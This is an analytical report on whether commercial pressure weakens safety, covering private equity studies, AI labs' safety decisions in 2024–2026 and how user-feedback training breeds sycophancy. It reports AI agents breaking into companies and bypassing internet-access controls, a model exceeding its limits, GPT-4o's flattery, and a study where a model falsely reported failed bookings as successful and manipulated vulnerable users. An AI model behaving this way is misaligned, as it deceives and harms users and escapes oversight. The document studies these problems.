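Private equity is a useful test because it removes the stock market but keeps the profit motive. A private equity fund buys companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and tries to sell them later for more than it paid. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied buyouts of listed American firms between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, and compared the four years before the buyout with the four years after. Annual injuries per hundred employees fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the matched workplaces, a drop of 11 to 15 percent.

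Cohn and colleagues also checked whether injuries had really fallen or the new owners were just reporting fewer of them. In surprise government inspections, the chance of a serious violation fell by 22 or 29 percent, depending on how many comparison workplaces they used. In interviews, executives described closer monitoring throughout the company after the buyout. The funds seem to have benefited too, since firms whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell.

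The fall in injuries was larger at firms that had shown signs of pressure for quick results, such as shareholders who traded in and out rapidly. An earlier version of the work, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), found no such fall at firms that were already private before the buyout. Both results fit the idea that leaving the stock market made the workplaces safer, though the researchers call this interpretation speculative. If it is right, a change from one profit-seeking owner to another was enough to relieve the pressure without nationalisation.

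### Deaths in nursing homes

Private equity had the opposite effect in American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that it raised patients' mortality by 11 percent. Earlier results from the same project covered more than 7 million patients between 2005 and 2017 and counted deaths during a stay or in the 90 days after it, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) notes that most of the homes were already run for profit, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of private equity from that of an ordinary profit motive.

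Nursing homes owned by private equity admitted healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made them look safer than they were. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences which home a patient enters but doesn't otherwise affect the patient's chance of dying. They also found fewer nurses, worse compliance with care standards and declines in patients' well-being, which help to explain the deaths. The 2021 version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, had estimated a 10 percent increase in mortality and 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

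In the summary of their working paper, Gupta and colleagues describe the effects of private equity as "nuanced", with bad outcomes for a subset of patients.

### Why the results point in different directions

These owners all wanted profit, so the profit motive alone can't explain why reactors and factories became no more dangerous, or even safer, while more nursing home patients died. One difference is whether an accident soon costs the owner money. A reactor that shuts down stops earning the same day. Injuries also cost a factory money, and Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that a firm's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises. But those costs tend to arrive late and are hard to see, so a manager trying to meet this quarter's forecast can overlook them. A nursing home that employs fewer nurses saves on wages immediately, and a patient's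 death doesn't interrupt its business the way a shutdown interrupts a reactor's.

Industries also differ in how well customers can judge quality and safety. The nursing home researchers suggested in 2021 that heavy government subsidy and poorly functioning markets could make strong profit incentives conflict with good care. A frail patient can't easily judge a home in advance or leave it for a better one. Diners can judge restaurants more easily, especially where inspectors publish their findings, and Cohn and colleagues cite research showing that restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity buyouts. Electricity buyers can't judge a reactor's safety, but a regulator can do it for them.

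Workers can also supply information that customers lack, if they can speak up without being fired. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studied American states that barred employers from firing people for whistleblowing or claiming compensation. Injuries fell substantially without a change in ownership, and the paper attributes 14 percent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of this rule.

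Debt may explain why private equity seems to improve safety in some cases and worsen it in others. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rise when a firm has more debt or its cash flow suddenly worsens, and fall when it receives extra cash. Safety also improved less after buyouts of listed firms when the buyer had borrowed more. In nursing homes, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group that summarised the 2021 paper, interest payments rose by about 325 percent after a buyout and lease payments by 75 percent, while cash on hand fell by about 38 percent. Many of these homes probably weren't under stock market pressure before the buyout, so they took on the financial strain without the relief that a listed manufacturer would have gained.

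A regulator willing to punish accidents can make them expensive for a private owner even when customers notice nothing. Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that the threat of punishment is a weaker substitute for customer pressure when the owner is a government.

### How far this carries over to AI

Injuries, missed water tests and deaths in nursing homes happen often enough for researchers to detect a change of 10 or 20 percent. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe, so nobody could detect even a much larger change in the chance of one. Hausman had the same difficulty with reactors, and had to assume that a plant with fewer fires and malfunctions was also less likely to have a disaster.

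That assumption is less likely to hold for AI. A company will quickly fix a fault that annoys its customers, because they complain and may leave, but a dangerous ability that no customer has discovered does the company no harm until someone uses it. Commercial pressure could therefore make models more reliable in everyday use but do little to reduce the risks that matter most.

The nuclear result depended on regulation as well as the market. Hausman stresses that her explanation relies on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Heyes, in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, points out that American law had largely relieved individual reactor operators of liability for damage beyond the plant. In practice, the regulator had to guard against catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI developers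 in the United States need no operating licence, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes on which to base premiums.

Hausman adds that an owner who expects a plant to close soon may stop paying for some repairs, because there are no future profits to protect. If investors have valued them correctly, the leading AI companies have large future profits to protect, but OpenAI still runs at a heavy loss. If AI companies behave like the firms that Cohn and Wardlaw studied, a sudden shortage of cash would be dangerous.

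Caskey and Ozel's result is more relevant to Anthropic now that the company is listed on the stock market, because analysts will publish earnings forecasts for it to meet. A government laboratory would have no earnings forecast, though public bodies can face deadlines of their own, as American drug reviewers do. An effect of 12 percent on injuries is little guide to how much testing an AI company would skip, but it suggests looking at the training and oversight that managers can cut without any immediate consequence. A private contractor in Hart and colleagues' model would cut in the same places.

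A government could act on this evidence without taking over the companies. It could make them pay for the harm they cause, protect employees who report dangers, buy only from developers with good safety records, and set up a regulator that can stop a model from operating. If it chose to own the developer instead, it would still need that regulator, and Konisky and Teodoro give reasons to expect the regulator to be more lenient with a public laboratory than with a company. A state monopoly would make this problem worse. A regulator can threaten to close one of several companies because others will carry on the work, but closing the only lawful developer would end the national programme, and the ministers who had funded it would have good reason to object.

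## Release and safety decisions at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

AI companies have publicly explained many of their safety decisions, and some employees have disputed those explanations. These decisions are more direct evidence on the question than power station accidents, because they concern frontier models and the people involved usually gave a reason. However, the evidence is weaker because the companies chose most of what outsiders can read.

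### Four steps towards less caution

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that was meant to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Because Leike blamed products and did not mention any rival, his statement is some of the best direct support for the public-mission claim. However, he criticized OpenAI's priorities without identifying a particular test it had skipped. Later that month he joined Anthropic.

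Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate a new model, down from months (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed them. The sources attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which may well explain part of the reduction.

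A few days after that report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. One clause lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause, but it makes the company's safety standard depend partly on how careful its competitors are.

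In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company stops while the rest of the industry keeps moving fast.

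| Date | Decision or complaint | Reason given | Pressure named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Leike says OpenAI put products before safety | Products took priority | Launches, and by implication revenue |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives testers days instead of months | Staff: the need to release quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI: more efficient tests | Launch date and rival |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards | A competitor might release a dangerous model without them | Rival |
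| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge to pause | Competitors would carry on | Rival |

Rivals appear in three of the four rows, and investors appear in none. If the stated reasons are the real ones, a public laboratory facing the same competitors would have had the same reason to loosen both policies. It might have kept longer tests because it would have had no customers waiting for a launch, although company staff mentioned competition in that case too.

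Investors may still have influenced the withdrawal of Anthropic's pledge, even though no one named them. The software blogger behind techtrenches.dev compares the pledge's history with the company's valuation, which was about $4 billion when Anthropic made the pledge and $380 billion in the month it withdrew it, but does not claim that one caused the other. A company worth more has more to lose by stopping, but Anthropic also had stronger rivals by 2026, so either explanation fits the dates.

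### Decisions to slow down

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both made choices that delayed their work. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after restarting that run, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. The August pause therefore seems to have done OpenAI little harm. Its revenue still grew by about half that quarter, although a delay in training would mainly affect sales of later models.

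An OpenAI agent in training got around the controls on its internet access on September 20, and the company responded that month by pausing other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

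News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. This is the clearest case of a commercial developer withholding a nearly finished product. OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors that same week, and Anthropic had just launched Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, judged that Anthropic would clearly have the best offering at least until OpenAI's next models arrived. Halting the rollout meant giving up a product launch and losing ground to a rival, but a second public disaster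 within three months might have hurt OpenAI more, so a purely self-interested company could have made the same choice.

Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November, eleven days after the company listed on the stock market, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage of building a model. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also moved more than 100 additional employees, including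 some senior technical leaders, to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). That may be the larger sacrifice, because those people would otherwise have been making the models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, supports him. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, as ABC News also reported. At that speed, stopping completely for six weeks would forgo about as much progress as stopping for three months would have in 2025.

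But Anthropic did not stop completely, and its partial stop may even raise revenue in the short term. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company as saying that customer demand exceeds its available computing power, and that it runs all its computing as one shared resource. Chips that would have trained the next model in November could therefore serve paying customers instead. Anthropic also kept releasing models. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Anthropic released two more models ten days before its listing, as techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Most of any financial loss will come later, if the company's next model is late and a competitor's is not.

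Google and Meta have also slowed some releases. Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think in December 2025 after delays for safety evaluations, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*. Gemini 4 Argon launched with restricted access in September 2026, and Mowshowitz described it as still in its evaluation period after Anthropic's share filing became public. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Neither company appears to have announced a pause in training on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Google was also slow to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. It reported this in September, after the Wall Street Journal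 asked about it.

Most of these pauses followed an accident or an alarming test result. They are good evidence that commercial developers will stop when a danger has become visible and embarrassing, but much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for a danger only its own staff suspected. Anthropic's November delay comes closest to that second case, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it.

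### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. He proposed slowing the growth of capabilities in three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and their companies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step without waiting for others.

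In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can improve its competitors in two ways. It can publish safety techniques for them to adopt, and it can become known for a responsible practice that attracts people who care about it. Amodei asks recruits who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He says that after a few such messages those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "race to the top". On this view, competition promotes safety, and a state monopoly would lose that benefit because nobody else in the country would be competing for the same recruits.

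The promise about evaluators is the best recent example of his theory. Sam Altman said almost immediately that OpenAI would do the same, and a voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies later recommended similar steps. Within weeks, one company's commitment had spread through much of the industry. Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but says that neither company has since given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to hide. A public laboratory wouldn't need to keep trade secrets from competitors, but it would very likely have state secrets to protect.

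Mowshowitz objects, more basically, that Anthropic can set an example from the front only by building very powerful AI quickly, which pushes its competitors to go faster too. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and he also says that the race to the top works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz concludes that raising standards this way isn't worth the extra speed unless the leading company's own standard is good enough, and he thinks Anthropic's is still badly inadequate. Their disagreement depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that careful engineering and a moderate pace are enough, in which case raising everyone's standards is worth some extra speed. Otherwise, the extra speed only brings the companies sooner to a danger that none of them can handle.

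Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports an exchange on this point between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the release of Claude Mythos for months, filtered biological information very aggressively, refused to sell to companies based in China, clashed with the Defense Department, and donated 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin pointed instead to the abandoned pledge to pause, $500 billion of computing deals, and a weaker compliance policy with no binding rules on the company's internal use of its models. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei listed were sacrifices, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

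The pledge is the hardest case to reconcile with Amodei's theory of a race to the top. It was Anthropic's most demanding commitment, and the company had more than two years to inspire others to match it. Kaplan's explanation implies that other companies had not matched it to any useful degree. A race to the top can spread practices that are fairly easy to adopt, such as giving evaluators access, without spreading the one that could put a company far behind its competitors.

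### What Anthropic told investors

A company must disclose its finances, management and business risks before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic filed the first public version of this disclosure, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it over the next few weeks. The filing is the most detailed public account of the pressures on a frontier developer, and Anthropic faces legal penalties if it misleads investors.

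Ordinary shareholders will have very little formal power. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and belongs to a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president. Anthropic's independent trust elects a majority of the directors, and the founders' share dominates the vote for the rest. Mowshowitz adds that the founders keep their 50.1 percent even if Anthropic issues more shares, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

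This protects Anthropic from the most familiar kind of investor pressure. If it misses a profit forecast because it spent an extra month on testing, outside shareholders can sell, but they can't vote Amodei out. The managers Caskey and Ozel studied seldom had such security. But the arrangement protects the founders' reckless decisions as well as their cautious ones, and the company's success has made the founders wealthy. Mowshowitz doubts the trust would be much of a check, since he sees it as a body for good governance in general, without a special focus on AI safety.

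The larger pressure comes from Anthropic's contracts to buy or lease more computing than its present income can support. Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Reuters had calculated at least $518 billion from an earlier confidential version, and MarketWatch reached $807 billion by adding up deals with different terms. Anthropic later disclosed a total of $895.4 billion through 2045 in an amendment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

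Anthropic has already committed some of that money. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts its minimum payments to its three big cloud suppliers at $276.2 billion, with about $121 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. If it uses less of Amazon's computing than it agreed to by April 2036, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

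Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. To pay its bills, Anthropic has to keep growing and probably has to keep producing models that customers prefer to its rivals'.

One of Anthropic's financing deals contains something close to a revenue target. The company may cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, a chip supplier. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic's revenue falls short of agreed conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may be able to convert the notes into shares at a 15 percent discount, UA.News reports. The extra interest on the full amount would be nearly $1.7 billion a year. A safety delay that reduced revenue enough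 would trigger the penalty just as a failed product would, and the founders couldn't use their votes to prevent it.

Anthropic has enough cash for now to absorb a six-week delay. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it raised $81 billion from the share sale, and its computing bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. Its contractual commitments are more likely to affect its decisions later in the decade, when larger payments fall due. A public laboratory that Congress funded year by year would not have signed such contracts without some assurance of funding.

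Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue growth, and that its directors' wider duties may conflict with shareholders' returns, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warned that AI-assisted research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race in which capability could outpace safety.

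Lawyers write these risk warnings as broadly as possible. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, told the Hindustan Times (*Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*) that disclosing a risk limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. A warning that safety could reduce revenue therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic expects to choose safety, or to lose much by doing so.

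As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will accept evaluators even if other companies don't, but regards the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing down as useless unless the whole industry takes part. The company also tells investors that its business will lose to its rivals if it can't "close the loop", which means using AI to build better AI with less and less human help. Amodei had singled out this process in September as a reason to slow down, so Anthropic's commercial reason to pursue it conflicts with its safety reason to hold back.

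### Five weeks later

Anthropic then appeared to delay training on its own, although it had said that a delay by one company would be of little use. The change was smaller than the headlines of 30 November suggested, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay in its October filing. The filing said that Anthropic had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. This was probably the same model. In his essay, Amodei added better alignment as a reason and gave January as the new date.

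The early disclosure weakens the suspicion that Anthropic took the public's money before announcing the bad news. People who read the prospectus knew about a delay and still bought the shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic had proposed two days before the listing. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay. Much of that rise may have been unrelated to safety, since funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day, as techtrenches.dev notes. Still, investors did not punish the company, perhaps because they thought that six weeks hardly mattered or, as Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict of patient shareholders, that a careful company was a better long-term bet.

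Anthropic's new waiting period for finished models gives a better idea of how far the company will go without its rivals. Amodei wants a law that would stop every frontier developer from using a much more capable new model in AI research for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment, and Mathur reports that it may lengthen the period over time. Safety work is exempt. Amodei hasn't said that competition explains the shorter wait, but the argument of both essays suggests it does. A public laboratory with the same competitors would face the same temptation.

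Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check either measure. The techtrenches.dev blogger points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone will decide which research counts as safety work. The blogger accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators with real employee-like access could check the rest, so the restrictions on them are more serious than they might seem.

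### Profit and rivalry arrive together

The reasons that companies give for their decisions also serve their interests. Competition is a more respectable excuse for weakening a promise than pressure from investors, so rivals may have mattered less than their frequent mention in the record suggests. Explanations for caution can be just as convenient. In September, shortly before Anthropic was due to list, Altman said that with everything happening in safety it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready to list before 2027. Former employees are freer to criticise, but they may have quarrelled with their managers or joined a competitor. The Financial Times' sources were anonymous.

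Even a completely honest executive might not be able to separate the pressure to keep up with rivals from the pressure to make money, because a company that falls behind loses customers, then revenue, then the investors who pay for its next model. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because Google's models were catching up. He reportedly delayed plans for advertising and shopping features so that staff could improve ChatGPT (*AI Roundup 147*). This postponed new sources of income, but the purpose was to keep the users on whom OpenAI's future revenue depends.

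Decisions about internal deployment could distinguish public mission from commercial motives better than product launches do, because a model used only inside the company earns nothing directly. If a company rushes such a model into its own research before testing it properly, the most likely reason is that it wants to build the next one before a rival does. Companies publish much less about these decisions than about product launches. The record also leaves out tests that nobody proposed because everyone knew there was no time, and those omissions might be better evidence of commercial pressure than any published policy.

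## How engagement metrics enter the training of AI models

Revenue targets, investors and launch dates influence the people who run an AI company. Engagement metrics can also influence the model, because developers turn users' reactions into training data. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their reactions may teach a model to please them at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. Market pressure is unlikely to correct sycophancy, because customers enjoy it.

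### From a click to a reward

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains and tests ChatGPT. The company first trains a text-predicting model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. When a new version looks promising, OpenAI tries it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by users' ratings and patterns of use. User reactions can therefore influence both the training of a model and the decision to launch it.

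Much of the reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such a program makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of the process,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

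where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20 percent of the time, and agreeing always earns one point more than correcting the mistake. With β = 1, training raises agreement to 40 percent, and with β = 2 to 65 percent. If correction earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to 8 percent at β = 1. A model that is sure of its facts changes much less. If it agreed only 1 percent of the time to begin with, β = 1 would raise that to just under 3 percent.

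Training therefore amplifies whatever preferences are in the reward, which can include a preference for agreeing with the user. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. For 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, agreement scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers to choose from grew, agreement became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but the exceptions were common enough to matter in a product with a billion users.

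### The April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first statement on the episode. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

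The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it can't show how much they contributed.

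OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The new version did well on the standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' approval. The company later called this "the wrong call".

The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, gave a slightly different account. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Approval and return visits are different measures. A thumbs-up may mean that an answer was useful, whereas return visits are closer to what a growing company needs. Both accounts could be right, since OpenAI's A/B tests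 record ratings as well as usage.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) connects the episode to the company's need to justify its valuation. The clearest sign of that pressure came in October 2025, six months after the update, when the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to The Decoder, the company aimed to raise daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. This shows that OpenAI had an engagement target, but not that it trained a model to meet it.

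OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. However, this flattery was crude enough to notice within a weekend, and a milder version might have kept its high ratings and stayed in the product.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A few months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) described experiments in training a model on simulated users' ratings. The researchers took a small Meta model that already had safety training and had it talk to other models playing the users. The simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process. In different settings, the model acted as a therapist, tried to book tickets with a tool that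 didn't work, advised people who were considering something harmful, or answered political questions.

When every simulated user was open to manipulation, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy model encouraged drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors and gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted them. The political model came to agree with even the most extreme views.

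Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and to advise everyone else properly. The background text described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that description. The resulting model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test would probably have missed the problem too, because it compares averages and the average user was satisfied.

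Safeguards worked only partly. Safety examples did little to change the therapist chatbot's behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about its failures, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

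The simulated users behaved as the researchers had instructed, so the experiment shows what training on exploitable ratings does to a model, but not how many real people would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues reply that a very small minority is enough, and OpenAI's experience strongly suggests that such a minority exists.

### People prefer the flatterer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. In response to requests for advice, the models approved about 49 percent more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

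The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. Participants either imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read one AI reply, or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Some got a reply or chatbot that took their side, and others got one that took the opposite side. These were the effects of agreement compared with disagreement:

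| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, though still clear. In that experiment, people also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it 8 or 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Participants often described flattering models as objective or fair. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to remove flattery because it brings people back, and they doubt that market forces alone will correct the fault.

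That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiments, because they had no neutral adviser. According to a 2025 preprint of the same study, one chatbot in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. People unsurprisingly preferred the first. A tactful adviser who saw both sides might have competed much better. Participants also reported only whether they intended to come back, and nobody checked whether they did. Heavy use may not be good for users, either. Joint research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that longer daily use was correlated with worse outcomes, but unhappy people may use chatbots more.

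### Advertising

Free ChatGPT users use computing power that OpenAI pays for, and they used to bring in no direct revenue. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States, according to Insider.gr. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, up from $100 million in April (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide As Advertising Revenue Hits $1 Billion*). By late October, the ads had reached 89 countries, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Only people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see them.

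Advertising revenue is still small. A billion dollars a year is about 2.5 percent of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate, or roughly a dollar for each non-paying ChatGPT user. But advertising brings in more when people return more often and stay longer, while a fixed-price subscription brings in the same amount however much someone uses it.

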